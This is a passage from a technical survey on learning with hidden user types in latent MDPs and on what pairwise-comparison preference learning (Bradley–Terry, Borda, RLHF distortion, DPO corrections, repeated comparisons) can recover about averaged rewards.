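*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* presents the first algorithm that explores latent MDPs efficiently without any separation between types, provided that the number of types M is fixed and the episode length H is greater than 2M. Without separation, earlier methods could need on the order of A^H episodes, where A is the number of actions. With five actions and 20 steps, that is about 10¹⁴ episodes.

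The moment method for shared transitions does not work here, because reaching a state is evidence of the type. In the three-step example, types 1 and 3 remain after a right first action, while types 2 and 3 remain after a wrong one. Averages over the remaining users therefore cover different populations, depending on the learner's earlier actions.

The 2024 algorithm relies on off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to judge another. In an ordinary MDP, this works if the old policy covered the situations the new one would encounter. The coverage coefficient measures this as the largest ratio, across all choices and steps, of the new policy's probability of making a choice to the old policy's. For example, if the new policy gives a long answer at step 3 in 20% of episodes and the old one did so in 2%, the coefficient is at least 10. If two models make nearly the same predictions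 about the old policy, the coefficient limits how much their predictions about the new one can differ, but there is no limit if the new policy makes a choice the old one never made.

With hidden types, the learner has to cover combinations of choices. The paper's coefficient compares the probabilities of groups of up to 2M − 1 choices together with their outcomes, separately for each type. The learner cannot calculate this coefficient because it cannot see the types, but only the proof uses it. The algorithm itself works as follows:

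1. Keep every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one.
2. Look for a policy about which two of these models clearly disagree. It is enough to check memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state and step.
3. Collect new episodes with combinations of this policy and earlier ones, switching between them at up to 2M − 1 chosen steps and sometimes taking a random action at a switch. Then return to step 1.
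4. When the remaining models agree about every memoryless policy, pick any of them and compute its best history-dependent policy.

The learner can find out where its models are wrong using only memoryless policies, because two models that make nearly the same predictions for all of these policies must also make similar predictions for policies that use the history. It still needs history-dependent policies to get the most reward.

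Each round at least doubles the tested policies' highest probability of moving one type from one particular state to another between two particular steps. A probability of 0.001 can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so the rounds must end. The number of rounds is at most on the order of MS²H times a logarithmic factor.

The full bound on the number of episodes is about

(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1) × M⁴H² / ε²,

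times logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate models. For two types, 20 states and 5 actions, the powers of S and A alone come to more than 10³¹, so the guarantee has no direct practical use. Its importance is theoretical. The exponent depends on the number of types but no longer on the episode length.

### Clues from outside the episode

A learner may find out the user's type after the interaction, for example if an assistant ends each conversation by asking whether the user prefers long or short answers. Kwon and colleagues show that the learner then doesn't need the types to behave differently, because it can keep separate records for each type. In the three-step example, type 1 stays only after the right action, so the learner can find the right actions one at a time. This takes at most about 150 trials with type 1 users, instead of a search through 125,000 sequences.

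The bound limits regret, which is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that does not see the type in advance. It is on the order of HS√(MAHK), so doubling the number of types, M, doubles the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss.

In *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Wang and Du (2022) removed most of the dependence on episode length. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the main term of their regret bound is √(V·M·Γ·S·A·K). Here V is the largest variance in total reward under any deterministic policy, and Γ is the largest number of states that can follow an action in a given state. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor √M in general.

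Other learners get a hint at the start, and even a weak hint can remove the exponential dependence on the number of types, as *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose that, in the three-step example, a hint picks out a group of users who are 40% type 1, 30% type 2 and 30% type 3. Within this group, 70% stay after the right first action, compared with 60% after a wrong one, so the learner can now recognize the right first action without knowing the other two.

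The number α measures the strength of the hint. With two types and a yes-or-no hint, α is the difference between the types' probabilities of a yes. The learner needs at most on the order of M⁸H⁴SA / (α⁶ε²) episodes, again with logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate models. This is still many episodes when the hint is weak, since α = 0.1 makes 1/α⁶ equal to a million.

A hint before the episode also creates a conflict that a hint afterwards does not. In the paper's hard examples, some hints nearly give away the type, and the learner should immediately give these users what they want. Other hints reveal nothing, and the best policy for those users depends on a hidden sequence of actions. The most efficient way to find the sequence is to experiment on users whose wishes are already fairly clear, but these users then get less than the learner could have given them. Regret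 over K episodes must therefore grow as K^(2/3) until K is exponentially large in the number of types. If the learner only has to match the best policy that ignores the hint, it can achieve √K regret. Over a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000.

Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the terms for the number of candidate models, the main guarantees are:

| What the learner can rely on | What else it needs | Cost |
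|---|---|---|
| Only its own episodes | A fixed number of types, H > 2M | (M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1) × M⁴H² / ε² episodes |
| Types that differ by δ at every choice | H above about δ⁻⁴, a good starting model | Regret of HS√(MAHK) |
| Stored records of types whose transitions differ at one common choice | Record length of M^(3/2) × time to forget the start | M²S records |
| The true type after each episode | Nothing | Regret of HS√(MAHK) |
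| A hint of strength α before each episode | Nothing | M⁸H⁴SA / (α⁶ε²) episodes, regret of order K^(2/3) |

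## What do comparisons reveal when each rater answers only once?

If each rater answers only once, comparisons may not reveal even which of two responses has the higher averaged reward. A learner that sees numerical rewards can always estimate the average, but it may need more than the average to adapt during an episode.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the other 30% prefer B by 4 units. B then has the higher averaged reward, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group chooses it 1.8% of the time, so A wins

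0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7%

of comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.07 would produce the same win rate. An assistant that gives a single answer should choose B for the first population and A for the second, but it can't tell from these comparisons which population it is serving.

The logistic function σ flattens large differences in reward. Raising a preference from 0 to 1 unit increases the chance of choosing the better answer by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about one. The mean of σ over raters is therefore not the same as σ of the mean. If every rater had the averaged preference of 0.5 for B, A would win σ(−0.5), or 37.8%, of comparisons.

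Strong preferences therefore affect the win rate little more than moderate ones do. If the minority preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, A's win rate would fall only from 51.7% to 51.2%, even though B's lead in averaged reward would grow from 0.5 to 11.3. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The response wins 56% of comparisons despite having the lower averaged reward.

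### What no method can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that no method can always rank options correctly by average reward, even with unlimited comparisons. Their proof assumes that raters always choose the option they value more. Let A be worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. B's average is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but it wins half of all comparisons in both. A deterministic algorithm must therefore return the same ranking for both populations, so it gets at least one wrong.

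A learner could tell this particular pair of populations apart if raters followed the Bradley–Terry model. B would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Raters' inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

They do not reveal enough to estimate the average reward reliably. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) consider two Bradley–Terry raters who are equally likely to answer each comparison, and a learner who knows every win rate exactly. They prove that for any algorithm and any margin of error, there is a pair of raters for whom the estimated average reward is off by more than that margin, even after adjusting for the additive constant that comparisons can never reveal. For example, A wins 60% of comparisons if both raters prefer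 it by 0.41. It also wins 60% if one rater prefers A by 9.2 and the other prefers B by 1.4, but then A's average lead is 3.9. Strengthening the first rater's preference further would raise the average without limit but barely change the win rate.

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous model of choice with at least two options and two types. They show in Proposition 5.1 that no algorithm can learn the ranking by averaged reward from anonymous comparisons, even if it only has to beat chance by a fixed margin. The result applies to algorithms whose number of comparisons may depend on the averaged rewards, but not on how the types' rewards are spread around them.

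That last condition matters if the two types are equally common. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the first and second types prefer A to B. A wins more than half of comparisons if σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) is above 1, which happens exactly when d₁ + d₂ is above 0. A majority vote on each pair therefore gives the right ranking if there are enough votes. But if one type prefers A by 11 and the other prefers B by 10, A has an average lead of 0.5 and wins only 50.0014% of comparisons. A learner would need over a billion comparisons to detect that lead. If the types have unequal or unknown shares, as in the 70/30 example, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the right ranking.

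The learner could try to correct for disagreement if it knew how much the types' preferences varied. Shirali and colleagues show that it cannot estimate this variation from anonymous data either, at least with M-estimators, a class that includes most practical learning methods. This limit no longer applies when two answers can be linked to the same rater. Procaccia and colleagues also note that their theorem does not conflict with results showing that mixtures of raters can be identified when there are enough options.

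### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. Their result assumes that the data compare all pairs of options equally often and that the reward model can assign any number to each option. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, with p(a, a) = ½. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over all options c.

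The fit chooses rewards r̂ that make the observed choices as likely as possible, usually with a penalty of strength λ on large rewards. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. Procaccia and colleagues write this condition as

Borda count of a = average over c of σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) + λ r̂(a).

The first term on the right is the Borda count that the fitted model predicts. If r̂(a) is greater than r̂(b), then σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) is greater than σ(r̂(b) − r̂(c)) for every c, and the penalty term is at least as large for a as for b. So a has the higher Borda count. If the rewards are equal, the Borda counts are equal too. The fitted rewards and the Borda counts therefore give the same ranking.

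Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

The Borda count can go wrong even when every majority vote is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, again with raters who always choose what they value more:

| Option | Value to people | Average value | Borda count |
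|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a has the highest average and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, which gives b the highest Borda count. Preference learning would therefore rank b first, even though a wins all of its comparisons.

Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who love a pretended to prefer c to b, b's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and a would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this incentive.

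### What a single reward can fit

No single reward reproduces the win rates in the table above. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a reward can fit win rates exactly only if each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of a beating c must then equal the odds of a beating b multiplied by the odds of b beating c. Here those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so a would have to beat c with odds of 13.5 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

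When no exact fit exists, the Bradley–Terry fit settles for the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues measure the distance for each pair by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the true win rate and q is the one the fitted model predicts. The divergence is zero if the two agree and grows as they move apart. Fitting the model minimizes the average divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. The fit is therefore most accurate for common comparisons, and it may badly misrepresent rare ones.

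Checking how well a single reward fits can reveal hidden types, as it does for the table, but a perfect fit does not mean that the fitted reward is the averaged reward. With two options, a single reward can fit any win rate strictly between 0 and 1. In the 70/30 example, it fits perfectly and puts A ahead by 0.07.

A single reward can also fit the comparisons perfectly in the earlier example of summary lengths. Two of the three types prefer a medium summary to a short one by 1 unit, and the third prefers the short one by 3. The medium summary wins 50.3% of these comparisons. It wins the same share against long summaries, while short and long summaries tie. A reward that puts medium summaries ahead by 0.013 reproduces all three win rates, although their average reward across the types is a third of a unit lower. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" because the winner is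 an option that no type strongly favors.

### How the sampled alternatives change the winner

The Borda count of an answer depends on which alternatives raters saw it with. The averaged reward does not. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common types and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
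| Averaged reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and wins 50.2% of its comparisons with response 1. But response 1 does better against response 3, winning 57.5% of comparisons compared with 52.0% for response 2, so sampling response 3 more often helps response 1 in the Borda count. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, response 2 comes first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but response 1 comes first when response 3 makes up 4%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct that ranking.

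The ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. If the data contain all three responses equally often, response 1 wins. If raters then choose more randomly, so that a difference of 2 units has the effect that 1 unit had before, response 2 wins, even though the averaged rewards are the same. Smaller effective differences fall on the straighter part of the logistic curve, where averaging votes is closer to averaging rewards.

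Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which response wins. If a response that both types value at 2 replaces response 3, response 1 wins with a Borda count of about 0.62, compared with about 0.55 for response 2. If the data included only responses 1 and 2, response 2 would win.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because adding copies of an answer makes comparisons with it more common. Procaccia and colleagues tested this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave the highest rewards to descriptions about romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, the highest rewards went to descriptions about art.

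Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In their experiment, this kept the rewards for the three topics roughly the same with and without the duplicates. The method does not recover the averaged reward, because their impossibility theorem applies to it too. They caution that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

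### When the ranking is right, and how often it changes

Preference learning ranks options by average reward in some mixed populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does so if the differences between a person's rewards and the population averages are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Roughly, all options must be equally controversial, and whether someone likes one option more than average must not help predict whether they like another more than average. Information about the Pell Grant breaks these conditions because it matters much more to some students than to others.

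Even a correct ranking of answers may not give the best policy. The policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, so the size of a reward difference affects how far it moves. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two reward functions can rank all answers identically and still lead to different policies. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. If the better answer's reward is higher by 0.5, the best policy gives that answer 88% of the time. If the fitted difference is only 0.1, the resulting policy gives it 60% of the time.

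Shirali and colleagues analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of sampled options. In 306 questions (20%), at least one mix produced a different ranking than sampling all options equally. The top option changed in 136 questions (9%). Since the averaged reward does not depend on the mix, at least one of the two rankings must be wrong whenever they differ.

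For half of the 306 questions, the ranking changed when less than 23% of the sampling probability moved from some options to others (a total variation distance below 0.23). With four options, a shift of 0.23 could raise one option from 25% of the sample to 48%. That is a noticeable change, but a developer who draws answers from a language model could easily end up with a less even mix.

In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and a small group with neither leaning. The Borda count put the third option first, although it was the second or third preference of every group. The averaged reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first preference of Republicans. Shifting the sampling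 by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

The test gives only a rough idea of how often the problem occurs. Respondents picked one option from a list and never compared two options directly, so the win rates come from a model of their choices. Treating each political group as a single type also hides disagreement within the group. The researchers searched for a mix of groups that would change the ranking, but a real dataset has only one mix, which may not change it.

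A second experiment by Shirali and colleagues suggests that a reward model can match the averaged reward fairly well even when types are hidden. They relabeled pairs of chatbot responses with the choices of three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium texts, and trained Llama-3-8B on one anonymous answer per pair. The reward model agreed with the averaged reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while the policy trained with DPO agreed on only 67.4%. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Most of DPO's errors therefore came from something other than the anonymous labels.

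### How much average reward can be lost

An error in the ranking does little harm if the options are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore studies how much average utility a method can lose. It divides the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method finds. The method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a rater chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

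If each rater answers once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½).

The numerator is the slope of the choice curve near zero, where the curve is steepest. The denominator is the average slope from 0 to 1. For β = 1, the two are almost equal and D is 1.08, so the best method loses at most about 8% of the achievable utility. D rises to 2.53 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10, and is close to β/2 for large β.

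An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time. Votes between the special answer and any other therefore split evenly, as do votes between two ordinary answers, and the learner cannot identify the special one. With 100 answers, it would probably pick an ordinary one, which has an average utility of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the special answer.

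Gölz and colleagues find that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves the lowest possible distortion. NLHF looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. They bound the logistic curve above and below by straight lines to turn this win rate into a limit on the ratio of average utilities. The limit is exactly D(β), and it holds for any reference model and any sampling of the comparisons.

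RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most D(β)², or 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, twice the lower bound. The result also applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could be much less useful on average than another on the list. They are also concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often, since the ranking depends on which models users see together.

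### Why two papers disagree about RLHF

The 2025 paper shows that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. For example, suppose β = 10 and there are three answers. Almost everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. On average, a is then worth 500 times as much as b.

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the rare people who love b almost always choose it. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. This is harmless if the policy can produce c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c, and the policy must stay so close to it that c remains very unlikely. The policy will then mostly produce a or b, and RLHF pushes it toward b.

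In this example, b comes out ahead of a only with an extreme dataset, in which c appears over 20,000 times as often as either of them even though the reference model almost never produces c. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do if the comparisons come from the same distribution as the reference model's answers.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They use B for an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. They show that in a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF grows as β × B, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate.

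The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The 2025 paper allows any mismatch between the data and the reference model, whereas the reply limits it to B. The reply also analyzes a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, so its guarantee may not hold without clipping. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers is close to the favorable case. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers could create a larger mismatch.

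*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* makes a good case that diverse preferences alone do not cause exponential losses, but it does not show that RLHF recovers the averaged reward. A plain-language summary of the paper says that with matching distributions, RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This seems to overstate the result for large β, since the theorem only bounds the loss by a constant multiple of β. The lower bound still applies, so for β = 5 no method that uses one answer per rater can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable utility.

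These are worst-case guarantees, and typical losses may be much smaller. The ratio also depends on where zero falls on each person's reward scale, which comparisons cannot reveal. In the 70/30 example, set the value of each rater's less preferred answer to 0. The averages are then 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.7. Adding 4 to every reward leaves all choices unchanged but reduces the ratio to 5.2/4.7, or 1.1. The loss is 0.5 units either way, and whether that is serious depends on what a unit means to the people affected.

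### Errors that the average hides

A policy can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. The paper studies whether a policy that is given some context about each user, such as saved instructions or settings, can achieve the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

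*Position* (2026), a paper on alignment with diverse users, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices estimated almost no preference on any of the five. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, about eight times as high. In a second simulation, the error within groups was 1.08 times the pooled error when the groups were alike and 4.32 times when they were most different. The paper recommends that researchers report the makeup of their groups and the errors within each, and test how much their conclusions depend on the assumed mixture.

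The simulation shows a different failure from the 70/30 example. If two groups are equally large and have exactly opposite preferences, the true average reward is the same for every option. A model that scores every option equally is then correct about the average. But as in world X, the average is not enough for an assistant that can learn a user's type during a conversation.

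## What do several answers from the same rater add?

Two answers per rater can show how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from lasting differences between people. Determining which option has the higher averaged reward may still require many more answers per rater.

Single answers can't separate the 70/30 population (70% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 4) from a uniform one in which everyone prefers A by 0.07, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons in both. Suppose now that every rater compares A and B twice, and that a given rater's second answer does not depend on the first. In the mixed population, both answers favor A with probability

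0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018² = 37.4%.

In the uniform population, the probability is only 0.517² = 26.7%. The full comparison is:

| A rater's two answers | 70/30 population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Both favor A | 37.4% | 26.7% |
| Both favor B | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 28.6% | 49.9% |

In the uniform population, half the raters contradict themselves when they answer twice, because their preference is so weak that each answer is nearly a coin toss. In the mixed population, most raters give the same answer both times. About 50 raters are enough to detect this difference of 21 percentage points, which is then three times the standard error.

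### Disagreement between people and within one person

The same comparison works without the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* codes an answer as +1 if it favors A and −1 if it favors B. A type's average answer is m, and the population average of m is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across types. It is 0 if all types have the same average answer, however inconsistent each person's answers are, and 1 if half of all people always choose A and the other half always choose B.

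A rater's two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, are independent once the type is fixed, so their average product for that type is m². Averaging over types and subtracting μ² gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m²] − μ² = τ.

This is the earlier calculation for pairs of rewards from one episode, applied to a single question asked twice.

The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 − 2D_same, where D_same is the chance that a rater gives two different answers. For two different raters, the average product is μ² = 1 − 2D_diff, where D_diff is the chance that they disagree with each other. Subtracting one from the other gives

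D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

In the 70/30 population, two raters disagree half the time, while a single rater gives two different answers 29% of the time. The gap is about 0.21, so τ is about 0.43. In the uniform population the gap is zero.

A developer needs raters to answer twice only to estimate the average product, and can estimate μ from a larger group who answer once. Squaring a noisy estimate of μ makes the estimate of τ too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of single answers, but the developer can correct for this.

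Raters will give persistently different answers if they hold different values, but also if they understand "helpful" differently. Either can produce a large τ. The paper therefore treats τ as a statistical quantity and leaves its interpretation open.

### What an "abstain" option adds

A forced choice also hides people who have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* uses α for the share of responses that are neither A nor B, such as ties and refusals. It assumes that people who would give these responses pick A or B with equal probability when the interface forces a choice.

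An even split between A and B then has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference when asked, but it changes at random | 0 | 0 |
| Half of all people always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 |

Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes the second explanation from the other two, because it is the only one in which raters never contradict themselves. Offering an abstain option distinguishes the third, because everyone would abstain if it were true. A developer needs both tests to tell all three explanations apart.

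Abstentions do limit τ. The paper proves that τ can take any value from 0 to 1 − α − μ², but no higher. If 20% of people choose A, 20% choose B and 60% abstain, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

The three explanations call for different responses. If people answer at random, a developer can average out the noise. If they have lasting differences, the assistant should adapt to each user. If they have no preference, the developer should ask a better question or leave the matter open. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* tests a rule that chooses among these responses by comparing τ and α with thresholds. In simulations with 512 single answers per question and no other data, the rule did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it detect lasting differences, and adding abstentions let it detect missing preferences, but it needed both to get all three cases right. The simulated raters followed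 the paper's assumptions, so the results check the mathematics but don't show how real raters behave.

Abstentions also require less data than repeats. The paper's guarantee requires sixteen times as many repeated pairs as answers with an abstain option, because the share of abstentions can be observed directly, while τ depends on a covariance.

### Correcting direct preference optimization

Neither τ nor α measures rewards, but Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to bring DPO closer to the averaged reward. DPO can do without a separate reward model because, when training penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference model, the best policy reveals the rewards behind it. The implied difference in reward between A and B is

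h = c × log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − c × log[π(B)/π_ref(B)],

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and c is the weight of the penalty. Ordinary DPO assumes that A wins with probability σ(h), which is wrong if people disagree. A Taylor expansion around the averaged difference adds a correction:

average win rate ≈ σ(h) + ½σ″(h) × V,

where V is the variance of the reward difference across people and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function.

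Anonymous answers do not reveal V, but linked answers give an estimate. Let J₁ be the chance that both of a rater's answers favor A, and J₂ the chance that the first favors A and the second favors B. Their sum is the win rate, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of the win probability across raters. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this into a variance of rewards:

V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(h)².

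Shirali and colleagues collect each rater's answers to any two questions and train a model to predict the two choices jointly. They then estimate J₁ and J₂ by giving the model the same question twice, so no rater has to answer a question twice.

The 70/30 population is a hard test for this correction. The true averaged difference is −0.5, so ordinary DPO's formula predicts that A wins 37.8% of comparisons, but A actually wins 51.7%. With the true variance of 5.25, the corrected formula gives 52.9%, close to the actual rate. But the logistic curve flattens the minority's strong preference, so the variance estimated from the linked answers is only 1.93. With that estimate, the corrected formula gives 43.3%, which removes about 40% of ordinary DPO's error.

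A learner does not have the true difference, so it has to solve the corrected equation for h. In this example the equation has several solutions, and the one nearest zero puts A ahead by 0.12. Ordinary DPO puts A ahead by 0.07, so the correction makes the error slightly larger.

No method could reliably do better with two answers per rater to this one question. Suppose half of the raters prefer A by 1.69 and the other half prefer B by 1.45. This population produces the same two-answer table as the 70/30 population, up to rounding, but here A, not B, is ahead on average, by 0.12. A third answer from each rater would help, because the probability that all three favor A is 30.4% in the evenly split population and 27.4% in the 70/30 one.

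When disagreement is milder, the first-order correction should work better. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user whose favorite responses lay at different points on a circle of 40 responses. Ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle, while the averaged reward was highest near the outer types' favorites. The correction moved the policy toward those responses, and making the correction stronger than its theoretical value moved the policy closer to the best policy. The underestimate of V may be one reason the stronger correction helped.

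### How many repeats does a correct ranking need?

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, by Shashaank Aiyer and Han Shao, studies how many answers per rater are needed to rank language models by average utility. In each context, which is one user with one task, the user compares the same two models d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing the better model is σ(β × difference in utility), where β is known and the same for everyone. The paper puts no limit on the number of types.

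A platform can add contexts fairly easily by recruiting more users, but getting more repeats in each context is harder. The paper notes that one Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. It therefore looks for the smallest number of repeats per context, d, that allows a correct ranking with some finite number of contexts, given that any two models differ by at least Δ in average utility.

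**Simple averaging needs many answers from each user.** It estimates the difference in utility separately in each context, by maximum likelihood, and then averages the estimates. It limits each estimate to between −1 and 1, since no true difference can exceed 1 in size, and this creates a bias. If a user's true difference is 1, chance can push the estimate below 1 but not above it. With β = 1, the estimate for such a user averages about 0.9 after 100 answers and 0.99 after 10,000.

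The bias does not cancel out across users. Suppose slightly more than a third of users prefer the first model by 1, and the rest prefer the second by 0.5. The first model is slightly ahead on average, but the limit affects its supporters much more than its opponents, so the method can rank the second model higher. Adding users then increases the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so reducing it below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

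**A series that needs far fewer.** Let p be the chance that a user chooses the first model. The difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds, divided by β, and it equals

(1/β) × Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here pᵏ is the chance that k answers in a row favor the first model, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that they all favor the second. If the learner has at least k answers per context, it can observe both without first estimating p for each user.

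With d answers from the same rater, the learner can estimate the sum of the first d terms. If the first model wins W of them, the estimate is (H_W − H_{d−W})/β, where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. The average of this estimate is exactly that sum. For example, with β = 1, four wins out of five give H₄ − H₁ ≈ 1.08. Five out of five give H₅ ≈ 2.28, while the ordinary log-odds would be infinite.

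For the 70/30 population, with differences measured in units of reward, the estimates average out as follows:

| Answers per rater | Estimated lead of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 20 | −0.27 |
| 100 | −0.48 |
| True value | −0.5 |

The ranking becomes correct at five answers per rater, but the lead is only 0.003, so a learner would need very many raters to detect it. The later terms matter because they show how strong the minority's preference is. Raters who prefer B by 4 units choose it ten times in a row 83% of the time, while those who prefer A by 1 unit do the same for A only 4% of the time.

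The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so Aiyer and Shao need only on the order of log(1/Δ) answers per context. A second method achieves the same rate by replacing each limited estimate with a corrected value from a table. For the series method, the number of contexts must still grow roughly as 1/Δ², as in ordinary polling.

A randomized method further lowers the average number of repeated answers needed. For each context, it draws a random number K and asks for K answers. It then uses the first K terms of the series, dividing term k by the chance that K is at least k to compensate for the contexts where the method stopped before term k. This technique, called Russian roulette, goes back to early work by von Neumann and Ulam.

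With the settings from the paper's experiments, 57% of contexts require only one answer, 11% require five or more, and 3% require ten or more. The average number of answers stays below 2.4 however small Δ is. A few users must still answer many times, so the maximum is still on the order of log(1/Δ). Another version has no maximum and does not require Δ in advance.

**No method can avoid the logarithm.** With d answers, the chance of any particular record is a polynomial in p of degree d. Two populations with the same first d moments of p therefore give every record the same probability, as the 70/30 and evenly split populations do for d = 2. Log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so the two populations can still have opposite rankings. Aiyer and Shao show that such pairs exist with a gap of at least about tanh(β/4)ᵈ/d. This bound shrinks exponentially in d, so the number of answers a learner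 needs grows at least logarithmically in the inverse of the smallest gap it must handle.

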